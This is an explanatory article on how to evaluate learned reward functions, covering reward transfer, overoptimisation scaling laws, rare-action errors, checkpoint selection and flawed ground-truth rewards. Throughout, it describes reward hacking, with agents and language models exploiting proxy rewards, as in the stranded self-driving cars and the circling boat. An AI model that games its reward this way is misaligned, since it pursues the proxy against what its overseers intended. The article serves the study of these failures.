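Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. Older methods trained a policy to completion every time they adjusted the reward, so they tested each version of the reward on a fully trained policy. Newer methods save computing time by adjusting the reward and the policy in small alternating steps. Using 100 expert demonstrations, *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these methods' final rewards could train a new policy in the same environment.

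Rewards learned with a conventional modern method mostly failed to train new policies. On the four-legged Ant the new policies ended with negative returns, and on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid they stopped improving well short of good performance. Sapora and colleagues then changed how the reward was learned, in ways that address the problems McKinney and colleagues describe. They kept all the agent's past behaviour in the training data, so that the reward network would continue to train on clumsy movement. They averaged five reward networks, each with its own policy. They also occasionally reset a policy to random weights while the reward was still being learned, so that the reward had to work for untrained policies too. Together with some smaller adjustments, these changes made retraining much more successful, though it was still slow on Walker and Ant.

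To speed up the new policy's learning, they added a potential of the kind Ng and colleagues described. They searched for one with an evolutionary algorithm, which tried 64 variations in each of 300 generations and adjusted towards those that made a new policy learn fastest. The search takes far more training than it saves, so it makes sense only if training is easy to run in simulation but hard to run on the real robot.

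Another solution is to finish learning the reward before training any policy. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) does this for imitation learning, on the grounds that a reward should stay the same throughout training. The usual score then comes from a policy trained on a fixed reward, as in offline preference-based learning.

### Starting from a trained policy

Some recent tests restart training without going back to random weights. This is more realistic for language models, because a model with random weights would produce only gibberish for the reward to score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, put a small language model through four rounds of collecting simulated preferences, refitting the reward and training. A much larger reward model served as the ground truth. Some runs continued each round from the latest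 policy, while others restarted each round from the model as it was before any training on rewards.

Here the restarted policies did better, especially when the reward model trained on the preferences from all the rounds. Continued policies often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and in one set of runs their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. So earlier training doesn't always raise a continued policy's score, and it can leave faults that persist when the policy trains on an improved reward. But restarting from a competent language model is much easier than starting from a robot that can't stand, so these results don't contradict those on HalfCheetah.

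The robot tests in *CriticHack* (2026) also start from a trained policy. The researchers train five policies per reward and always score the final checkpoint rather than the best. But they acknowledge that, in one set of experiments, the starting policy had been trained on data weighted by the reward it later optimised. A good result in those experiments wouldn't show that the reward could teach the task to a policy that hadn't been trained on such data.

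### A new body or a new map

A reward can train new policies well in its original environment and still fail when the *dynamics* change, meaning the rules that determine which state follows from an action. Fu and colleagues identified one cause as shaping, which adds a potential to a reward r. Demonstrations can't distinguish the shaped reward from r because the same behaviour is best under both. If the reward network takes only a state and an action as inputs, it ties the potential to the action, which is correct only if that action always leads from that state to the same next state.

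Suppose that a van loses 1 point per move under the true reward r until it arrives. From a junction, the main road takes three moves and the back road five. The learned reward r̂ adds to r the change in a potential equal to minus the number of moves remaining. Every move along the main road then earns 0 and the back road earns −2 in total, so the van correctly takes the main road. Roadworks then close the main road, and a van that tries to enter it stays at the junction. Each attempt still earns 0 under r̂, which is better than −2, so the van keeps trying. After 100 attempts it has lost 100 points under r, whereas it would have lost only 5 on the back road.

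Fu and colleagues proved that if the ground-truth and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the best policy in one environment, it will also produce the best policy under any other dynamics. The proof requires the original environment's states to be sufficiently connected, a condition that *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates in terms of the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities. The proof doesn't strictly cover the walker, because the walker's ground-truth reward includes a small penalty for torque.

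In their experiments, a reward based on states alone could guide a new policy through a maze after the researchers moved the wall, while rewards based on states and actions encouraged the old, blocked route. They also disabled and shrank two legs of the simulated ant. The table compares results for the disabled ant with results for the ordinary ant, which come from a separate benchmark. All results are averages of five runs, and the ratios are calculated from the returns.

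| Method | Return, ordinary ant | Plain ratio | Return, disabled ant | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on r | 1,537.9 | 1.00 | 315.5 | 1.00 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | 1,358.7 | 0.88 | −58.8 | −0.19 |
| State-only reward | 1,089.3 | 0.71 | 130.3 | 0.41 |

GAIL's policy scored higher on the ordinary ant, but it failed to move the disabled ant forward. A new policy trained on the state-only reward got the disabled ant to turn to face the right way and crawl on its hind legs. Its ratio was only 0.41, but the old movements were useless in the new body, so only a method with a usable reward could adapt.

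Sapora and colleagues ran similar tests with altered limb lengths and joint ranges, and with a 5% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one. New policies trained on their shaped rewards did better than policies that copied the expert's actions, most clearly with altered bodies.

Leaving actions out of the reward doesn't guarantee transfer, because the training data may not be enough to tell which features of a state matter. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward fitted directly to the true rewards along an expert's path in a small grid world. The fitted reward closely matched the true rewards on that path, but in a changed version of the world it would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero. More varied training data can help. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards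 via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect demonstrations under several different dynamics and choose the ones that will most reduce uncertainty about the reward, so fewer demonstrations are needed.

A low score in a new environment can come from errors in the learned reward or from errors in working out the best policy for that environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two. Training a reference policy on r in the new environment, as Fu and colleagues did, helps to tell them apart. If that policy also does badly, the cause may be the algorithm or the task.

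### When the original policy is enough

Someone who only wants a robot that walks may not care whether r̂ can train a new policy, because if the original policy walks well, they can keep it and discard r̂. McKinney and colleagues accept that this may be fine if the policy only has to work passably in the environment where it trained. But they argue that such a method is learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as a helpful intermediate step, rather than learning a reward.

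The dispute is partly about terminology, and the objection is right for many practical purposes. If the policy is lost, its owner can repeat the whole procedure, and 2,000 comparisons at three to five seconds each take a person about two or three hours. But a paper that claims to have learned a good reward is claiming more than that its robot walks, and normalised return doesn't support the extra claim.

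The stronger test is necessary when somebody wants to reuse r̂. If they plan to switch to a better algorithm or a larger policy network, they should freeze r̂ and train new policies from scratch with that algorithm or network. McKinney and colleagues' test, which reused SAC with the same settings, is the minimum here, because a different algorithm may explore states that SAC never reached. For a new body, the new policies have to train in that body, as with the disabled ant. For a new environment, they have to train under the changes that matter, such as moved walls or less reliable motors, and success under one change is only weak evidence of success under the others.

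## How the score depends on the strength of optimisation

Every normalised return comes from a training run with a particular algorithm, network size and number of steps. Premise 4 is that the result doesn't depend on these choices, so a stronger algorithm or a longer run with the same r̂ would still produce a policy that does well under r. In practice, a good r̂ can get a low score if the training is unsuitable, and a bad r̂ can get a high score if training stops early.

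A low score is easy to explain when the algorithm can't do the task with any reward. Advantage-weighted regression, for example, learned very little from the expert HalfCheetah recordings even with r. Dividing by the return of π_r partly corrects for this, because that return is lower too. A low score is harder to explain when training on r succeeds and training on r̂ fails, even though r̂ correctly identifies the best action in every state.

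### When the fitted function is an advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a wrong assumption about how people answer can lead to this. The usual formula assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip. Suppose that a task gives a reward of −1 per step, and that the agent moves towards the goal in one two-step clip and away from it in another. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, but most people would choose the first. Knox and colleagues therefore assume that people judge a clip by its regret, which is the return lost by not taking the best actions. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent spent two steps going the wrong way and needs two more to get back.

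For a single action, the negative of this regret is the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

V\* is the expected return from acting optimally from state s onwards, and Q\* is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally after that. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action. If people's answers follow regret, a network fitted with the usual formula approximates A\* instead of r. Researchers who then train a policy on it are treating an advantage as a reward.

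Using the exact A\* as the reward does no harm. No policy can earn a total above zero, and only a policy that always takes a best action earns zero, so the best behaviour is the same as under r. A\* is the shaped reward that results from Ng and colleagues' ideal potential, so it is unusually easy to learn from.

A fitted version has errors, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step. In the delivery van example, each move loses the van 1 point, so moving forwards has an advantage of 0, waiting has −1 and moving backwards has −2. Suppose the network instead learns 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, each 1.5 too high. Forwards is still the best action in every position, so a van that simply takes the highest-valued action delivers its parcel. But a van that maximises the sum of these values can gain half a point per move by waiting, so without discounting it does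 best by never arriving.

The score also depends on the agent's discount factor γ. On the last square, arriving at once earns 1.5, while waiting once and then arriving earns 0.5 + 1.5γ, so waiting is better if γ is above two thirds. The same r̂ would get the maximum score at γ = 0.5 and fail completely at γ = 0.99.

Knox and colleagues generalise this with loops, sequences of actions that end in the state where they began. If some loop has a positive total under the fitted function, the agent can circle forever and will avoid ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, it will act to end the episode. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with a simulated teacher that judged clips by regret. In each run they compared a policy trained on the fitted function with one that took the highest-valued action in every state. The two policies differed in 75 runs, and in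 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better. In the other two runs, both policies were close to optimal.

The error is therefore often harmless, which may be why the usual formula works as well as it does. Researchers can make the formula safer by adding clips in which the episode has ended and the final state repeats with zero reward. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Fixed-length episodes remove the problem of a uniform constant, but an agent can still stay wherever the network's value for the best action is too high.

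In another test, on 100 grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from the fitted function than from r. Metcalf and colleagues' learned rewards for the quadruped also sped up learning, which can push the score of a short run above 1. If a trained policy scores badly on a small task, the policy that takes the network's highest-valued action is also worth scoring. A good score would mean that the answers taught the network the right behaviour and that the problem is using its output as a reward.

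### Accurate rewards that train policies slowly

Training can also be slow because r̂ gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy currently does. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this with language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* In their setup, the policy is the language model, an action is a whole response to a prompt, and the reward is a single number for that response. They used a large existing reward model as the ground truth.

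The *accuracy* of a learned reward is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth. Its *reward variance* measures how widely its scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward can rank every pair correctly and still have a low variance if its scores differ widely only among responses that the policy almost never writes.

These algorithms make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

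The test used the language model Pythia-2.8B. The learned rewards were trained on different mixtures of data written by the policy and data from an existing dataset. Another, artificial reward was made by squeezing the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

| Reward | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
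|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Learned from the existing dataset | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The squeezed reward raised the true score more slowly than less accurate rewards did, and its policy was still behind after six passes through the prompts. Normalised return measured at that point would be lower for a perfectly accurate reward than for a mediocre one. After one pass, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed reward, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship can differ for other sets of rewards.

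During about the first two passes, training on one of the learned rewards produced a higher true score than training on the ground truth. With longer training on learned rewards, the true score levelled off sooner than it did with the ground truth, and could then fall. The same r̂ can therefore score above 1 early on and below 1 later. It can also suit one policy better than another, because its variance depends on which responses the policy already writes. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four publicly available rewards, the best reward differed between models.

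### The rise and fall of the true return

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the later fall. Their ground truth was a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, used in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then fitted smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and trained policies on the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

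The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This compares the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the new policy's responses, and averages the logarithm of their ratio. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the formula that fitted best for reinforcement learning was

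$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The constant α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends downwards. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gold score returns to zero at e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and by d = 7.4 the policy is no better than before training. If the reference policy earns 1.5 on this scale, the same proxy has a normalised return of 0.91 at the peak, 0.42 at d = 6 and 0 at d = 7.4. (The formula breaks down very close to the start, where it would imply an infinitely steep rise.)

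For larger proxy models, α stayed about the same and β was smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Adding a penalty for KL divergence to the reward made the gold score level off earlier, without improving the best trade-off between gold score and distance. The penalty worked like early stopping in this set-up, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

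Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with a proxy score one point higher then raises their expected gold score by half a point, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

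Later research extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked at the amount of feedback in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

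$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. More optimisation helps only until K reaches about log M. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed the square root of log M closely, although log M itself fitted almost as well in many cases. Taken at face value, the formula says that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so this remains to be tested with reinforcement learning.

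### One rarely visited action

A learned reward can be almost exactly right on its training data and still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose a van can take a bridge, a main road, or a ford where it gets stuck. The ford makes up 1% of the training data.

| Route | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 49.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Main road | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
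| Ford | 1% | 0 | 1.5 |

The average error is only 0.015, because the one large error has a weight of 1%. But a policy that maximises r̂ always takes the ford and earns no true reward.

The same reasoning applies to any set of actions. Let p(a) be the share of action a in the training data, and suppose that the average error is at most ε. The error on a can then be as large as ε/p(a). If the true reward of a is Δ below that of the best action, an average error just above p(a)Δ is enough for the learned reward to rank a highest, and a policy that maximises the learned reward then has a regret of Δ. Regret can therefore be high even when the average error is low, if bad actions are rare enough in the training data.

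A sufficiently low error does give a guarantee. Let p_min be the smallest share of any action. Since the policy prefers its chosen action to the best one only because of errors on those two, its regret satisfies

$$r(a_{\text{best}}) - r(a_{\text{chosen}}) \;\le\; |\hat{r}(a_{\text{best}}) - r(a_{\text{best}})| + |\hat{r}(a_{\text{chosen}}) - r(a_{\text{chosen}})| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

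In the example, this limit is 0.015/0.01 = 1.5, which is more than the van could lose. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 0.001 or less. The required error is even lower for a walking robot, because it can reach many states that hardly appear in any dataset.

Weak optimisation hides the problem. Suppose that the van starts with a policy π₀ that takes the routes as often as they appear in the data, and that training changes it to

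$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{k\,\hat{r}(a)}$$

where k is the strength of optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar policy in an example where the overrated output starts with a probability of 2%.

| Strength k | Share of trips through the ford | Return under r̂ | Return under r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
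| 6 | 28% | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 52% | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 89% | 1.45 | 0.11 |

The perfect policy earns 1, so the last column is also the ratio of each policy's return to the perfect policy's return. A researcher who trained at strength 3 would report 0.85 and might well call r̂ a good reward, while one who trained at strength 12 would report 0.11 for the same r̂.

More data doesn't improve a learned reward if it compares the wrong actions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, a 2023 paper, gives an example with four actions whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. A teacher compares the first two actions hundreds of times, but the second and third only once. There is about a 27% chance that the teacher prefers the second action to the third in that single comparison, even though the third is better. When this happens, the fitted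 reward often favours one of the two worst actions, and more comparisons between those two don't correct the error.

A high correlation between r and r̂ does not prevent optimisation of r̂ from lowering the true return either. The correlation is 0.83 on the van's initial routes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some initial policy, and getting a lower true return than that policy had. By this definition, the van's behaviour at strength 6 is reward hacking. They found the same pattern in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in a language model.

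The true return doesn't have to fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if r̂ is r plus a constant, choosing the best of several responses by r̂ never lowers the true return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) estimated how common the fall is by generating many small environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimising the proxies with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rewards were randomly generated, so the figure for rewards learned from feedback could be quite different.

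### More capable agents

A more capable agent can find behaviour that a weaker one never reaches. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine hand-written proxy rewards in four simulated environments. They varied the size of the policy network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In some tests they also varied the length of training or the precision of the agent's actions and observations. Five of the nine proxies led to a low true return, and in four of those cases the return dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability.

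In one of these cases, an agent controls self-driving cars that have to join a motorway full of human drivers. The true reward penalises long journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stranded.

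The two rewards favour different behaviour in this invented example. Suppose 20 cars have to cover a kilometre. If one car merges and all 20 drive at 18 metres per second, the average journey takes 56 seconds. If that car first waits for ten minutes, and every car drives at 20 metres per second when moving, the average speed is initially 19 metres per second instead of 18, but the average journey takes 80 seconds, including the wait.

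Pan and colleagues later sorted their policies for this task into acceptable and problematic ones, leaving out unclear cases. Seven of the remaining 23 were problematic. The policy they chose as a trustworthy standard had a single hidden layer of four units. A test using only networks this small would have made the proxy look like a good reward.

Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. However, they tried only two sizes, and both models could already write competent answers, whereas Pan and colleagues' smallest networks may have been unable to carry out the harmful strategy. Greater capability also helped in some cases. On the video game Riverraid, where one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while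 shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally earned more points in the game as well.

### Reporting the curve and choosing the checkpoint

A single score can be taken from the peak of the curve or from its end, and the two can differ greatly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports both for language models trained on rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score kept rising. On science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5%, about a third higher than its later average of 50.4%.

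Researchers should plot the ground-truth return, the learned return and the return of π_r against the amount of training, all on the same axes. The plot should start at the initial policy, because the ground-truth return can begin to fall early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a 476-step run in which a model's accuracy on 84 legal test questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. An average over training would obscure this fall, and a plot that began at step 45 would miss it.

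The horizontal axis can show training steps or KL divergence, but KL divergence is a poor way to compare different algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same improvement, reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy than choosing the best of several responses does.

The score depends on the stopping rule as much as on the curve. Picking the best checkpoint requires r, and in the van example it would mean stopping at strength 3 and reporting 0.85. A user who has only r̂ would see the learned return keep rising and end up at strength 12, with a score of 0.11.

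Choosing a checkpoint by r also favours lucky measurements, as does taking the best of several runs as the reference. If 20 checkpoints all have a true normalised return of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measurement will be about 0.89 on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes this upward bias, but the checkpoint was still chosen using r.

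Choosing by r is reasonable for finding the most that a reward could achieve. Aouad and colleagues did so because they wanted to know how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. But the result is an upper limit and shouldn't be presented as the return a user can expect. When Pan and colleagues compared early and trained policies, they took the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward as the trained one, which is a rule a user could follow.

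A user could also fix the number of steps in advance, limit the KL divergence, or ask people to compare the behaviour of several checkpoints. The last option requires more feedback, which should count towards the total. Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true return, given certain information about how far the proxy may be from the true reward. But in about four fifths of their experiments the true return never fell, so stopping earlier could only have left it the same or lowered it.

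The clearest report would give one score for a checkpoint chosen without r and another for the best checkpoint according to r. It would also state whether r was used to choose the learning rate, network size or discount factor, since tuning these on the ground-truth return, like selecting a checkpoint by it, uses information that would be unavailable if r were unknown.

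## When the ground-truth reward is itself a proxy

Premise 5 is that the ground-truth reward r expresses what people want. If it doesn't, a learned reward can pass every test described so far and still train a robot that nobody would choose. Normalised return can't reveal the problem, because it uses r to measure the robot's performance.

### Rewards written for training

Benchmark designers needed rewards that an algorithm could learn from in a reasonable time. Such rewards can leave out a lot, as the three terms of the *Walker2D* reward show. The table gives each term's total for a robot that walks at two metres per second for a full episode.

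| Term | Reward at each step | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 1 | 1,000 |
| Forward speed | 1 per metre per second | 2,000 |
| Torque penalty | −0.001 times the sum of the six squared torques | Between −6 and 0 |

A robot that strains every joint to its limit throughout the episode loses 6 points out of 3,000, which it can recover by walking six millimetres per second faster. Someone sharing a corridor with this robot would care about noise, wear, wasted energy and sudden lurches, but they barely affect r. The upright bonus makes up a third of the total, even though its main use is to give a robot that can't yet walk something to improve during training.

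The robot-arm tasks in Meta-World also have rewards of this kind. Lee and colleagues chose *dense* rewards for their benchmark, which give the agent useful information at most steps. With a *sparse* reward, such as a single point for finishing the task, the agent would also have had to find that point by trial and error. But they scored the robot arms by success rate, using Meta-World's own test of whether the arm had completed the task. The simulated teacher still based its answers on the dense reward, so its answers and the arms' scores came from different sources.

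### Return against success rate

The choice between return and success rate matters only if they sometimes rank policies differently. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) report both for ten Meta-World tasks in *PAWS*. Their method learns from comparisons which clips contain good actions, then adjusts the policy on whole clips instead of single steps. They tested it with a simple network and with a transformer, against five earlier preference-based methods and behavioural cloning. The table gives averages over the ten tasks, with 500 comparisons per task. The average returns are calculated from the per-task returns.

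| Method | Success rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS, simple network | 78.3% | 1,450 |
| PAWS, transformer | 78.2% | 1,276 |
| Preference Transformer | 73.5% | 1,357 |
| P-IQL | 70.7% | 1,216 |
| CPL | 67.6% | 1,348 |
| CPL with a KL penalty | 67.3% | 1,288 |
| IPL | 59.8% | 1,152 |
| Behavioural cloning | 57.3% | 1,154 |

Taranovic and colleagues describe the order of methods on each task as largely unchanged when return replaces success rate. In these averages, the same method ranks first on both measures and the same two rank last. But the transformer version of PAWS falls from second by success rate to fifth by return. On the window-closing task, it succeeds 98% of the time but has the lowest return of the eight methods, while CPL succeeds 85% of the time and has the second-highest return.

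Some of this disagreement may be due to copying errors. Behavioural cloning and P-IQL have exactly the same average return on eight of the ten tasks with 500 comparisons, and on all ten with 50, although their success rates differ every time. On the peg-insertion task, for example, both have a return of 1,281, but one succeeds 48% of the time and the other 78%. So the results suggest that return can identify the best and worst methods on these tasks, but they are poor evidence about the order of the methods in between.

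Because a dense reward counts every step, return can disagree with task success. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and each step earns between 0 and 10 points, in proportion to how far the window has closed. One arm closes the window steadily over 400 steps and then holds it shut, which earns about 3,000 points. Another closes it nine tenths of the way within 50 steps and then stops, which earns about 4,275. The second arm has the higher return even though it never fully closes the window.

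Success rate has the opposite weakness: it ignores everything except whether the agent finished. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, measured how much information this loses on text games, programming and office tasks, and small grid worlds. When judged by success, two systems tied on about 75% of the individual tasks. Counting partial progress reduced the ties to about 50%, and counting the speed of that progress as well reduced them to about 35%. None of these experiments involved learned rewards, but success rate would likewise fail to distinguish two robot arms that both open a drawer 99% of the time, one gently and one by wrenching it.

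Adding the average time taken doesn't necessarily solve this. In an example from Diaz, system A completes all five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and system B completes four in an average of 7.75 steps. A looks better on both measures, but B was faster on each of the four tasks both completed. B's average is worse only because it doesn't include the fifth task, which A finished in a single step. Whether B is the better system depends on how bad a failure is compared with a delay, which neither average measures.

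A finer measure also needs somebody to decide what counts as progress. Diaz acknowledges that the method becomes less valid if the intermediate goals don't match what people find useful. A dense reward has the same weakness.

### A higher score for the worse policy

Suppose that people could put a number on how well each policy meets the intended objective, using the same scale as r.

| Policy | Return under r | Normalised return | Value to people |
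|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, trained on r | 1,000 | 1.00 | 400 |
| Policy A | 850 | 0.85 | 800 |
| Policy B | 990 | 0.99 | 380 |

B has the higher normalised return, but A is worth more than twice as much to people. The reference policy, which defines a full score, is worth only half as much as A. This could happen if r rewards speed and the reference policy runs fast and violently. B would then closely imitate the reference policy, while A would move a little more slowly and much more smoothly. The reward that trained B may copy r more accurately, including r's faults.

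How much r can still show depends on how far it is from the intended objective. Let J(π) be the return of policy π under r and U(π) its value to people. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε for the policies under comparison. If policy 1 has the higher return, then U(π₁) is at least J(π₁) − ε and U(π₂) is at most J(π₂) + ε, so

$$U(\pi_1) - U(\pi_2) \;\ge\; J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) - 2\varepsilon$$

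If the lead under r is greater than 2ε, the policy with the higher return is also better for people. A smaller lead doesn't show which policy is better for them. B leads A by 140 points, which would be enough if ε were 50. If ε were 100, B could be worth as little as 890 and A as much as 950. For the plain ratio, the required lead is 2ε divided by the reference policy's return, or 0.10 and 0.20 in these two cases. Papers often rank methods by smaller differences than these.

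In the table, r is wrong by 50 points for A and by 610 for B, so ε is 610 and the required lead is 1,220. No two policies with returns between 0 and 1,000 could be that far apart.

The bound can be too pessimistic, because errors that affect all policies equally cancel out. If r overstated the value of every policy by 600, it would still rank them correctly. Only differences between the errors can change the ranking. Here B leads A by 140 under r, but r overstates B by 560 more than it overstates A, so A is actually better by 420.

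It is hard to estimate ε. If r were never wrong by more than c at any step, the returns over H steps would differ by at most cH. An error of 0.1 per step would then allow a difference of 100 over 1,000 steps, and only leads above 200 would count. Some theoretical research assumes such a limit. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a proxy can, in many realistic cases, be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

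Checking r on ordinary behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because a policy trained on r, or on a good copy of it, tends to find states where r is too high. ε is therefore likely to be larger for trained policies than for the behaviour the designer had in mind. To estimate ε properly, people would have to judge the trained policies themselves.

### Rewards that led to the wrong behaviour

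In some documented cases, the policy with the best return was plainly not what anyone wanted. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. If a researcher used that game's score as r, the circling policy could be the reference policy, and a policy that finished the race would then get a normalised return below 1.

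Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list similar faults in the hand-written rewards they set out to repair. Besides the traffic task described above, they used these three tasks.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns even when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
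| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Counts tomatoes as watered whenever the agent is at the sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

The researchers could identify these faults because each task also has a second reward, which they treated as the ground truth. If they had had only the faulty pandemic reward and used it as r, the policy with permanent lockdowns would have been their reference policy, and any learned reward that reproduced it would have scored about 1. The insulin task simulates the reversed ranking, because the faulty reward penalises the cost of the policies that are best for the patient. A learned reward that led to better treatment could therefore score lower.

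The second reward is also a choice that people could dispute. The pandemic version has to weigh health against economic and political consequences, and two governments might weigh them differently.

According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, designers usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and edit the reward to remove unwanted behaviour. This can eventually produce a usable reward, but the designer fixes only the faults that the agent's behaviour exposed. A stronger agent may expose others, as the larger networks did in the traffic task.

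The definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, applied above to a learned reward, can also show when r has failed as a stand-in. Its base policy π₀ is some existing behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. Let u be a reward that expresses the intended objective. Then r is a correlated proxy for u if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{r(s,a)-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{u(s,a)-\bar{u}}{\sigma_u}\right] > 0$$

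where the averages r̄ and ū and the standard deviations σ_r and σ_u all come from the states and actions that occur under π₀. For reward hacking, the policy trained on r must also do worse than π₀ on the intended objective:

$$U(\pi_r) < U(\pi_0)$$

Both conditions are necessary. Without the correlation, training on the exact opposite of u would count as reward hacking, although nobody would consider that a reasonable proxy. Without a threshold for failure, it would be unclear whether a mediocre policy counts. Laidlaw and colleagues adopted this definition partly because an earlier one was so strict that the only unhackable proxies were essentially rescaled copies of the true reward.

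In the invented example, the reference policy is worth 400 to people. If they already had a simple controller worth 500, and r correlated with u on that controller's behaviour, training on r would be reward hacking. If the controller was worth only 300, training on r would not be reward hacking, because it would have raised the value from 300 to 400. But r would rank B above A in both cases. Training on a reward can therefore fall outside this definition of hacking even when the reward is a bad standard for comparing policies.

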